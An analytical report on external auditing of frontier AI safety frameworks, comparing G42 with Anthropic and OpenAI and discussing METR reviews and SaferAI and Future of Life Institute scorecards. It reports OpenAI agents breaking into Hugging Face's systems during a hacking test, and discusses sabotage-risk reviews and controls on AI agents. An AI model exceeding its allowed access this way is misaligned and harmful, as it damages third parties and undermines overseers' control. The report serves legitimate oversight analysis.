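G42 may fall outside the proposal. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and focus on models whose weights are not public. They exclude companies that only deploy other developers' models. A company that trails the leaders might reasonably buy a smaller audit, but it would still need to explain which claims the auditor had verified and which the auditor had accepted without checking.

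Some of the paper's authors work for organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, that assess AI systems or other products and could gain work if auditing spread. That does not make the argument wrong, and the paper openly discusses auditors' failures in other industries. But much of its case relies on analogies with finance, aviation and food safety. Nobody yet has evidence that companies audited at these levels have fewer serious AI incidents than unaudited ones.

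Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access available to ordinary users. Assessments were usually one-off, conducted under confidential contracts, and focused more on models than on the organisations behind them. System cards sometimes mentioned outside testing without naming the tester, so readers could not ask the tester what it had found.

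### Anthropic's promised compliance review

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review roughly once a year to assess whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic expected to refine the list of commitments because nobody had done such a review for a similar policy before.

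Anthropic's promise to commission an external review was among the easiest to check in METR's comparison, because it specified a subject, an approximate interval and a reviewer from outside the company. Such a reviewer could find failures like the testing lapses that Anthropic disclosed in 2024. But the promise did not require Anthropic to publish the review or name the reviewer. It is unclear whether Anthropic commissioned a review before it replaced version 2.2 of its framework, and therefore whether the promise had any effect.

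The best-documented outside reviews of Anthropic's work concern its risk reports. Their reviewers assess whether the evaluation results justify the company's conclusion, whereas a compliance review would check whether Anthropic ran the evaluations it had promised.

Under Anthropic's current arrangements, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one and argued that it should do so next time "at minimum". The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so a reviewer they chose would be more independent than one chosen by management.

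### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR first reviewed a report on sabotage, the risk that an AI system will act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In the report, Anthropic argued that this risk was "very low" for its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment but cautioned that such a review is narrower than a full outside assessment, in which the reviewer would build its own case about the risk.

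Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the 11 February version and a revised version that it received on 3 March (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted further analysis in places.

METR's next review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

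Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a probability below 50%. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems with this evidence:

- One of the five never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the probability below 50% and one gave no clear answer.
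- The lowest available answer covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. An employee who thought there was a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was impossible.
- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the exchanges.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. Another heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
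- Ruling out full automation was not enough. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still accelerate dangerously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. This included its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's original evidence.

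METR (2026) flagged the miscounted answer as a significant issue in its original review. It also prepared an updated version without this point because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The episode is good evidence for giving reviewers access to internal material. METR learned about the missing answer from its correspondence with Anthropic, so someone with only the public documents could not have found the mistake. The episode also shows why reviewers need to judge a company's conclusion separately from its argument. Reporting only that METR agreed the risk was very low would be accurate, but would leave out most of what the review found.

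The review could not have affected the model's release, because Opus 4.6 had been publicly available since February and METR formally began its review on 6 March 2026. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered its final versions on 27 April. For a model that might be dangerous, the company would need to start the review before launch and wait for the result.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the whole review. To its credit, it did not do so and made no redactions, even though the review was unfavourable. But when a company has this right, readers cannot infer much from the absence of a critical review, because the company could have blocked one. METR says it wants future agreements to let companies redact only sensitive information.

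### The Frontier Risk Report and embedded evaluators

METR obtained better publication terms for a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents inside these companies will deliberately cause harm. It considers whether agents had the means, a motive and the opportunity to do so between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

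According to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies let METR test internal models and see their chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public evidence about how they control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide whether the public report disclosed their non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control over the report.

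Companies could still conceal an embarrassing fact by refusing to disclose it. METR reduced this problem by stating that its report notes every redaction of information that was important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check this statement, but it means they need to trust METR's judgement about what is important, rather than the companies'.

The exercise's length looks closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2 on the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, though it covered four companies and more than one system. Its subject was also much narrower than a full framework, so a favourable result would not show that a company's filters could stop a novice from getting help with a biological weapon. Participation was voluntary, and G42 did not take part.

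Reviewers can learn more by working inside a company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in May, mentions a red-teamer who had recently spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic. An embedded reviewer can ask engineers questions as they arise, and may notice a risky practice that nobody thought to write down.

In September 2026, two months after the incident involving Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. In early October, the pledges were less than a month old, and it was too early to tell whether they had changed how either company works. Signs of progress would include disclosure of the evaluators' names and start dates,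 what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

American banking regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners gain detailed knowledge, but they can also come to share the outlook of the people they see every day. AI companies with embedded evaluators could reduce this risk by rotating them and having another organisation employ them. Evaluators should also report to someone outside the company's management, since one who can only complain to the head of the project has little more power than an employee.

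### Who pays, and who chooses?

An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors would be especially exposed to this pressure because there are few frontier developers. A specialist firm with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

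The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people wait a set period before moving between an auditor and a developer. It also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Companies could, for example, pay into a common fund that assigns each one an auditor. An auditor's next contract would then no longer depend on a favourable report, but someone independent would have to run the fund.

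A reviewer funded by donations does not have to charge the company it reviews. METR, a non-profit, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. But a donor-funded reviewer still needs the company's cooperation, and may worry that the company will refuse access next time if the report is harsh. Donors are also unlikely to pay for annual audits of every developer that might need them.

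The right to choose the auditor can matter as much as the fee. If G42's management could interview several firms and hire the most accommodating, strict rules on payment would do little good. G42's directors could instead appoint the auditor for a fixed term of several years and explain publicly if they ended the appointment early. American listed companies already have to report a change of financial auditor and say whether they had disagreed with the previous one.

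Government auditors would avoid both problems. But Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because, they argue, most governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with the technology. This division of work is reasonable if the supervisor can punish negligent auditors. Without such a supervisor, the quality of a private audit depends on how much the auditor cares about its reputation.

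### Secrecy, expertise and standards

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. A full account of how Model B helped novices could help an attacker, and a detailed description of G42's security controls would help a thief. Financial auditors and penetration testers (specialists hired to break into computer systems) handle similarly sensitive material under strict agreements. An AI company could have a few members of the audit team come to its premises to read the most dangerous documents. The auditor could then give the directors a full report and the public a shorter one.

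Withholding the conclusion is harder to justify than withholding the details. The public can safely know that a filter failed, and does not need to know which question got past it. If G42 publishes only favourable conclusions, readers will have to treat a year without a report as a warning.

Qualified auditors are also in short supply. METR did not closely examine Anthropic's claim that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields, saying it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. G42's two thresholds concern biology and cybersecurity, so even METR, one of the most experienced AI evaluators, would need help to audit them. The audit team would also need Arabic speakers to test Arabic-language products.

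Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire subcontractors or form a consortium. This would fill gaps in expertise, but it would also raise the cost and make it harder to tell who was responsible for a mistake. They also propose accrediting auditors, with specialist qualifications for particular fields. Accreditation takes time, and strict requirements in the first years would leave even fewer auditors available.

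Many companies have little internal audit work for an outside auditor to use. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal audit. An outside auditor can save time by checking and reusing the work of good internal auditors, but has to gather more of the evidence itself when there is no such work.

The lack of an agreed standard may be the biggest obstacle for G42. An auditor can check whether the frontier committee approved Model B before launch, but certifying that the product withstands a "determined" actor is much harder. G42 has not defined "determined", so two competent auditors could examine the same results and reach opposite conclusions.

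Brundage and colleagues favour letting auditors set their own measures and criteria over having them merely confirm the company's chosen tests. The auditor could decide how much effort the attackers should make, publish that figure, and report whether the product withstood the attacks. This would work for a single audit, but results from different auditors would be hard to compare. Statutes that require audits may eventually supply common criteria. For longer-term supervision, Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of American public companies.

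Developers can also meet a standard without reducing the danger it is meant to address. If every auditor used the same biology questions, for example, developers could train their models to refuse only those questions. Part of each test should therefore stay secret and change regularly, and auditors need the freedom to investigate problems the test does not cover.

G42 can begin without waiting for all this. Its directors could hire an organisation that did not help write the framework to carry out a compliance audit. The auditor would choose models at random from the repository, check each required step, and bring in biology and cybersecurity specialists to attack one product in English and Arabic. G42 would publish the auditor's name, the criteria, the conclusion and a statement about redactions. If none of its models is close to a threshold, G42 should have few dangerous details to redact,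 so it would be better placed to publish the result than the developers METR has already reviewed.

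## Transparency reports and outside scorecards

Until an auditor publishes its findings, readers have to judge G42's framework by the company's own reports and by outside scorecards. G42 issued its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in October 2025. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute publish scorecards that compare AI developers, but only SaferAI's covers G42.

### What a useful report contains

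A useful transparency report lets a reader follow each model from its first test to the decision to release it. For Model B, from the invented example, G42 would need to publish seven things:

1. Models covered. The report should list every model to which the framework applied that year, including models that only employees use. Without a full list, readers cannot tell whether the company left out an awkward case.
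2. Threshold results. For biology and for cybersecurity, G42 would state whether Model B was below the threshold, had reached it, or fell in between because the tests could not rule it out.
3. Levels assigned. These are the deployment mitigation level (DML) and security mitigation level (SML) that the model needed, and the ones it achieved.
4. Safeguards tested. Readers need to know who attacked the product, for how long, and how often they succeeded.
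5. Decisions and reasons. G42 would report whether its frontier committee approved the launch, and on what conditions.
6. Breaches. These include skipped tests, late reviews and exemptions. A statement that there were none is also useful, because the company can be held to it if a breach comes to light.
7. Review findings. The report should give any outside reviewer's conclusions and the company's response.

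For a model far below both thresholds, all this could fit in one row of a table. Only the details of the tests and attacks would be sensitive, and G42 could leave those out.

### What G42 reported in October 2025

When G42 announced the framework, it promised a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments". The report, published eight months later, explains how the company assesses its AI systems but does not assess any particular model or give a threshold result, DML or SML. G42 requires red-teaming but reports no results from it, and describes its committees but none of their decisions. G42 also does not say whether there were any breaches.

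The report is more informative about G42's wider programme for responsible AI, although much of that was still to come.

| Area | In place by October 2025 | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | A basic course, completed by 92% of full-time employees | In-depth courses for engineers, data scientists and product managers |
| Responsible AI Ambassadors | A network across the business units | Advanced training for the ambassadors |
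| Risk assessment | Assessments before development, deployment and procurement | Separate measures of performance and responsibility |
| Model records | The model repository | Risk information in the model cards |
| Suppliers and customers | A checklist of more than 40 questions for AI that G42 buys, and conditions on the use of models it supplies | Nothing specific |
| Incidents and monitoring | An anonymous hotline | Structured incident reporting and continuous monitoring |
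| Outside checks | None reported | Annual external audits |

The 92% figure is the clearest evidence of completed work, but the course has little to do with the frontier framework. It covers AI risks, ethical requirements and the European Union's AI Act. An employee could complete it without learning how to test a model for biological capabilities or what DML 2 requires. The technical staff who would need that knowledge had not yet received their specialised training.

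The report mentions Jais, Inception's Arabic language model, only when discussing its training data, to which a G42 training and employment scheme had added 14 billion Arabic tokens (words or pieces of words) and two Gulf dialects. It does not mention K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in September 2025. G42 may have assessed both models and found them well below its thresholds, which would be unsurprising, but the report neither gives that result nor cites a document that does.

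G42 describes two public leaderboards as examples of its evaluation work. MEDIC tests medical models on reasoning, ethics, language, learning from context and clinical safety. AraGen scores Arabic answers on six qualities, including correctness and harmlessness. These leaderboards could help a customer choose a model, but they would not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. G42's X-Risks Leaderboard does cover biology and cybersecurity, but the report leaves it out.

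G42 should already have the missing results. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it committed to preparing internal reports with detailed capability results at least every six months and sharing them with its governance board and Executive Leadership Committee. Counting from February 2025, it should have prepared at least one by the time the transparency report came out and at least three by August 2026. G42 could show that it is following this part of the framework by publishing the date of each internal report, the models it covered and a one-line conclusion for each model.

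In G42's defence, this was its first report, and it covers all of responsible AI, from privacy to energy use. G42 also commits to little public detail in its framework. SaferAI gave the framework 25% for sharing evaluation results, compared with 90% for Anthropic's and 75% for OpenAI's and Microsoft's. Omitting results therefore probably doesn't breach the framework, although the report falls short of the "risk assessments" in the press release.

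### The three-phase plan

G42 gave no calendar dates for the three phases of its plan. It announced the framework on 6 February 2025, so the first phase would have ended in early August 2025 and the second in early February 2026. The table compares each promise with what G42 has made public.

| Phase | Promise | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | Governance structures | G42 named its governance board at the start, but its Executive Council was only "ready to actively engage" in October |
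| | Foundational security protocols | G42 listed a Cybersecurity Risk Framework among its policies in October, but gave no model's SML |
| | Capability definitions | The framework defined biological and cybersecurity thresholds from the start |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | Scaling up safeguards | G42 reported new checks on suppliers and conditions for customers in October, but gave no product's DML |
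| | Red-teaming exercises | G42 required them, but did not report how many it had run or what they found |
| | Monitoring | G42 was still introducing continuous monitoring in October |
| From February 2026 | Continuous improvement and adaptive safety technology | G42 has not yet issued a progress report covering this phase |
| | External collaboration | G42 announced a partnership on AI governance in February 2026 |

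The first phase has the best record, mainly because setting up a board and defining thresholds produces documents that outsiders can read. Even in this phase, G42's October 2025 report repeated the press release's claim of a threshold for autonomous decision-making, a claim that does not match the online summary.

The second phase is harder to judge, because the transparency report came out only two months into it. G42 did not use the report to measure its progress against the three phases. It mentioned a detailed two-year roadmap for responsible AI but gave no milestones from it.

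The collaboration G42 announced in February 2026 is meant to help organisations in the Middle East and the Global South deploy and govern AI. That may be valuable to customers, but it is different from letting outsiders examine G42's own models. G42 also said it had issued a Responsible AI Compendium, in addition to its transparency report.

G42 intends to update the transparency report every year, so the second edition is due by the end of October 2026. In April, G42's website still presented the 2025 edition, and a web search in early October found no newer one. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published in September 2026, includes a section summarising the company's risk management steps and its progress over the past year. G42 could add a similar section giving the status of each phase and of all 23 initiatives in its Responsible AI Policy.

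### A comparison with Anthropic's reporting on Claude Opus 4.6

Leading developers usually publish this kind of information for each model. OpenAI commits to releasing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasoning for each major deployment decision. Anthropic's reporting on Claude Opus 4.6 is a good comparison because METR has examined part of it in detail.

That reporting and METR's published review together cover the model, the threshold result, the reasons for it and the outside findings. Anthropic has reported past breaches separately, in its policy's changelog. The section METR reviewed is about automated research, so readers would need other evidence to judge how well the filters stop biological misuse.

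Anthropic's claims were also specific enough for METR to find an error in them, the miscounted survey answer. An outsider could not find a similar mistake in G42's report, because G42 made no claim about what any of its models can do. A report that has attracted criticism is therefore not necessarily worse than one that has attracted none.

Like G42, many other developers disclose little. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that transparency about foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) declined in 2025 after improving in 2024. Developers of frontier models also rarely reported results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

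### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each area counts for a quarter of the total.

SaferAI gives a framework 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard, with steps at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks and suggestions for improvement.

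Anthropic came first in SaferAI's ratings of twelve frameworks with 34%, and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 was third with 24%, ahead of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting the best commitment on each criterion from any of the frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying commitments their competitors have already made.

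G42's total conceals large differences between criteria. It scored 90% on five of them and 0% on 22.

| Criterion | G42 | Highest score among the others |
|---|---|---|
| A risk committee of managers | 90% | 25% (Meta) |
| External audit | 90% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Security standards described for each threshold | 90% | 75% (Google DeepMind and Meta) |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | 90% | 90% (Anthropic) |
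| Sharing information with industry and government | 90% | 90% (Anthropic) |
| A dedicated executive risk officer | 25% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| A named owner for each risk | 0% | 75% (Microsoft) |
| A directors' committee that oversees risk | 0% | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
| Risk culture | 0% | 75% (NVIDIA) |
| Evidence that deployment safeguards are sufficient | 0% | 25% (six companies) |

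Some weaknesses are common across the industry. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven scored 0% on internal audit. G42 got some credit for promising internal audits of compliance.

G42 ranked high largely because of its governance score of 38%, second only to Anthropic's 49%. It scored 17% for identifying risks, 18% for analysing them and 24% for treating them. If SaferAI had left out governance and averaged the other three areas, G42 would have come fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

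Under SaferAI's weights, G42's promise of external audits contributes about 2.3 of its 24 points, and its promise of a governance board another 1.4. Without them G42 would have scored about 21%, the same as Meta. But no external review of G42's compliance has been published, and the board criterion requires a committee that "meets regularly", which cannot be confirmed from a framework's text.

#### SaferAI's connection with G42

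SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The scorecard's criteria also come from an earlier paper that shares several authors with the scorecard. People who help write a framework will naturally include what they already think it should contain, so a good score for G42 partly shows that it took their advice.

This does not make the scores wrong. G42's 22 zeros are hard to reconcile with simple favouritism, and anyone can check the published reasons against the framework. SaferAI quotes G42 as promising annual external audits "to verify compliance with the Framework", whereas METR's comparison quotes a promise of an external review "to ensure adequacy". The first wording supports a score of 90% better than the second does. It is worth checking the full framework to see which quotation is correct, or whether it contains both.

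#### What SaferAI can show over time

Repeated scoring can reveal when a company has quietly weakened its commitments. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. By August, the company said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind originally defined one threshold partly by a doubling of research speed compared with 2020 to 2024, but later replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". SaferAI lowered both companies' scores on the relevant criteria.

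The scores also go out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the figures here come from SaferAI's original study and describe the frameworks as they stood then.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on a much wider range of evidence. It uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. It also sent each company a survey, which five completed.

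Seven outside experts then awarded grades from A to F in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, counting an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as zero.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
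| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and was the only company to improve its grade, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so a slightly higher grade from one reviewer could have kept it at C+.

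Existential safety was the weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grade, D+, and six of the nine companies failed. OpenAI overtook the others in practice-based risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with various outside testers, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+.

G42 is not in the index. The institute chose companies mainly by model capability, using a public leaderboard from April 2026, and made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. The Asian companies are all Chinese. G42's absence therefore reflects its position behind the leading developers and is not a judgment of its safety practices.

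The index's criteria are still useful for assessing G42. Under risk assessment, the reviewers consider what a company has done, rather than what it has promised, in six areas: dangerous-capability tests, efforts to elicit those capabilities, uplift studies with human participants, independent review of the evaluations, outside testing before release, and payments to people who report flaws. They would find very little to grade in any of the six in G42's October 2025 report.

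### What the scores measure, and what they miss

SaferAI scores only the frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, also counted system cards and research papers, which favored large companies because they publish more of them. Restricting the evidence makes the comparison fairer, but a company can gain points for a promise it breaks, or get no credit for good work that its framework does not mention.

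Both errors could affect G42's scores. Its 90% for external audits stands whether or not any audit takes place. It scored 0% for risk culture, although it later reported training 92% of its full-time staff. SaferAI could not consider that training, which might not have earned a high mark anyway.

Companies behind the frontier may also find it easier to make ambitious promises. SaferAI found that companies other than the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. It acknowledges that this may be because these companies face less pressure to carry out what they write.

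A commitment may be poor even if the company keeps it. SaferAI scores only whether a commitment is present, so a company could hire an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems and still score well.

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to measuring conduct because it considers incidents, test results and how companies treat whistleblowers. But it depends mainly on what companies disclose, and has to assume that their official statements are true. It cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, for example, because they rarely publish that information. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are also weak evidence of safety, because a careful company could reasonably choose not to meet them. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there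 is scientific consensus that it would be safe.

Both scorecards put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they are not fully independent. The institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although its own reviewers chose the grades. Both scorecards could therefore overlook the same problems.

When the scorecards disagree, differences in method often explain why. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. The Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall, partly because it also counts research and disclosure. SaferAI's one-point gap is too small to matter, since a judgement on a single criterion can move by 25 points.

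### Should AI companies meet standards from other industries?

SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, which have spent decades learning to manage serious risks. It calls the result an aspirational benchmark and accepts that low scores may be natural for a young industry. It uses the benchmark anyway because, it argues, regulators, investors and the public may expect the same level of assurance from AI companies as from other companies whose mistakes could kill people.

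The strongest objection is to the criteria for measuring risk, which give full marks only if a company expresses the risk it will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. All twelve companies scored 0% on this. Engineers at a nuclear plant can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail from long operating records, then combine those rates to estimate the chance of an accident. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and malicious users deliberately look for the weakest point.

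Suppose that between 10 and 1,000 people a year would try to use Model B to make a weapon, and that each would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding because of it. The expected number of successes would then be between 0.001 and 10 a year. With a range that wide, G42 could put the risk above or below its limit by choosing its assumptions, and the resulting figure would look more rigorous than it was.

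SaferAI answers that AI companies have less room to learn from accidents, because some possible harms are irreversible and capabilities can improve unpredictably. That is a good argument for deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable. A company can state its limit even when it cannot estimate the risk precisely, and readers will notice if it later raises the limit. But a framework with a number is not necessarily safer than one without, and a scorecard that rewards the number alone may encourage companies to invent one.

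Another objection is that detailed commitments can stop a company from adapting as it learns more. Anthropic gave similar reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. Companies in other industries also change their rules, but they usually have to explain the change to someone outside the company. SaferAI credits Anthropic with publishing its reasons, which lets outsiders debate them.

The borrowed criteria for governance are much easier to defend. A company can name someone responsible for each risk, or give internal auditors a route to the directors, without predicting what its next model will be able to do. By SaferAI's scoring, a company that copied the best existing commitments would get 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that good governance practices are available and most companies have not adopted them. These practices do not always prevent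 failure, since some large banks had risk officers and numerical limits before the 2008 financial crisis and still collapsed. But G42 could raise three of its zero scores, for risk owners, oversight by directors and risk culture, without any advance in the science of AI evaluation.

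## What companies did when keeping a commitment was costly

A commitment binds a company if it changes what the company does. A developer that promises to test its models gives up nothing if it would have tested them anyway. To judge a case, a reader needs to know which version of the commitment was in force beforehand, what the company did, what it gave up by doing so, and whether another motive explains its conduct equally well.

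It is hard to tell whether a company paused because of its framework or for other reasons. Suppose G42 held Model B back for two months because its filters fell short of DML 2. If the model also crashed whenever customers connected it to their databases, G42 might have held it back without any framework. Outsiders rarely learn what a company would otherwise have done, so they have to rely on indirect signs, mainly timing. A pause probably comes from a written rule if it begins when a test result arrives and covers the work the rule names, but it may not if it begins after a public embarrassment.

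### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment and security standards. The rule then in force, described in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, required the company to apply these standards if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic had not made that determination for Opus 4, so it applied the standards.

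This is good evidence that the text influenced what Anthropic did. Without the rule, Anthropic could have argued that nobody had shown Opus 4 to be dangerous. No scandal had forced it to act, and it had begun the work before Opus 4 was ready. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but the company started preparing because it expected that later models might.

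Keeping the commitment was a moderate burden. Filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions about biology, but Anthropic launched the model and the safeguards together, so there is no sign that it lost time. It also had a commercial reason to meet the security half of the standard, because the model weights are among its most valuable assets. The filters are better evidence that Anthropic acted because of its commitment, since refusing to discuss biological weapons brings in no revenue, though an AI company also has an obvious interest in keeping its product from being linked to terrorism.

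The rule probably did change Anthropic's conduct, but the company had also just made the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, who are especially hard to defend against because they already have some access. On launch day, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of weakening what it had promised.

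### Did the framework or the Hugging Face incident cause OpenAI's pauses?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the attack, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

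OpenAI slowed down several kinds of work that summer. Two of its statements, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), make it possible to match most of these slowdowns to a cause.

| What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident |
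| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some training for Astra | Mainly the incident |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | The finding of 7 August |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, in addition to training and testing | The finding of 7 August |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August | Both |
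| Limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at launch | Astra's cyber capabilities, which OpenAI classed as Critical on 1 September |

The incident cannot fully explain the restrictions specific to Astra. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release, and the company paused work that did not meet this requirement as soon as it could no longer rule out that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

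The incident changed how OpenAI handles models below the Critical level more than the framework did. Before July, the company mainly monitored large training runs and employees' use of frontier models, and did not cover every test or training run that involved tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, starting with models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had classified as High. OpenAI also concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

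OpenAI reported that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Limiting Astra's cyber functions also made many security firms wait for the features they would most want to buy.

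But the slowdown was short. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, and released the model within days. The company made this judgement itself, against its own standard that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about 1 in 12 requests, so OpenAI had to rely on its filters and account monitoring to catch them.

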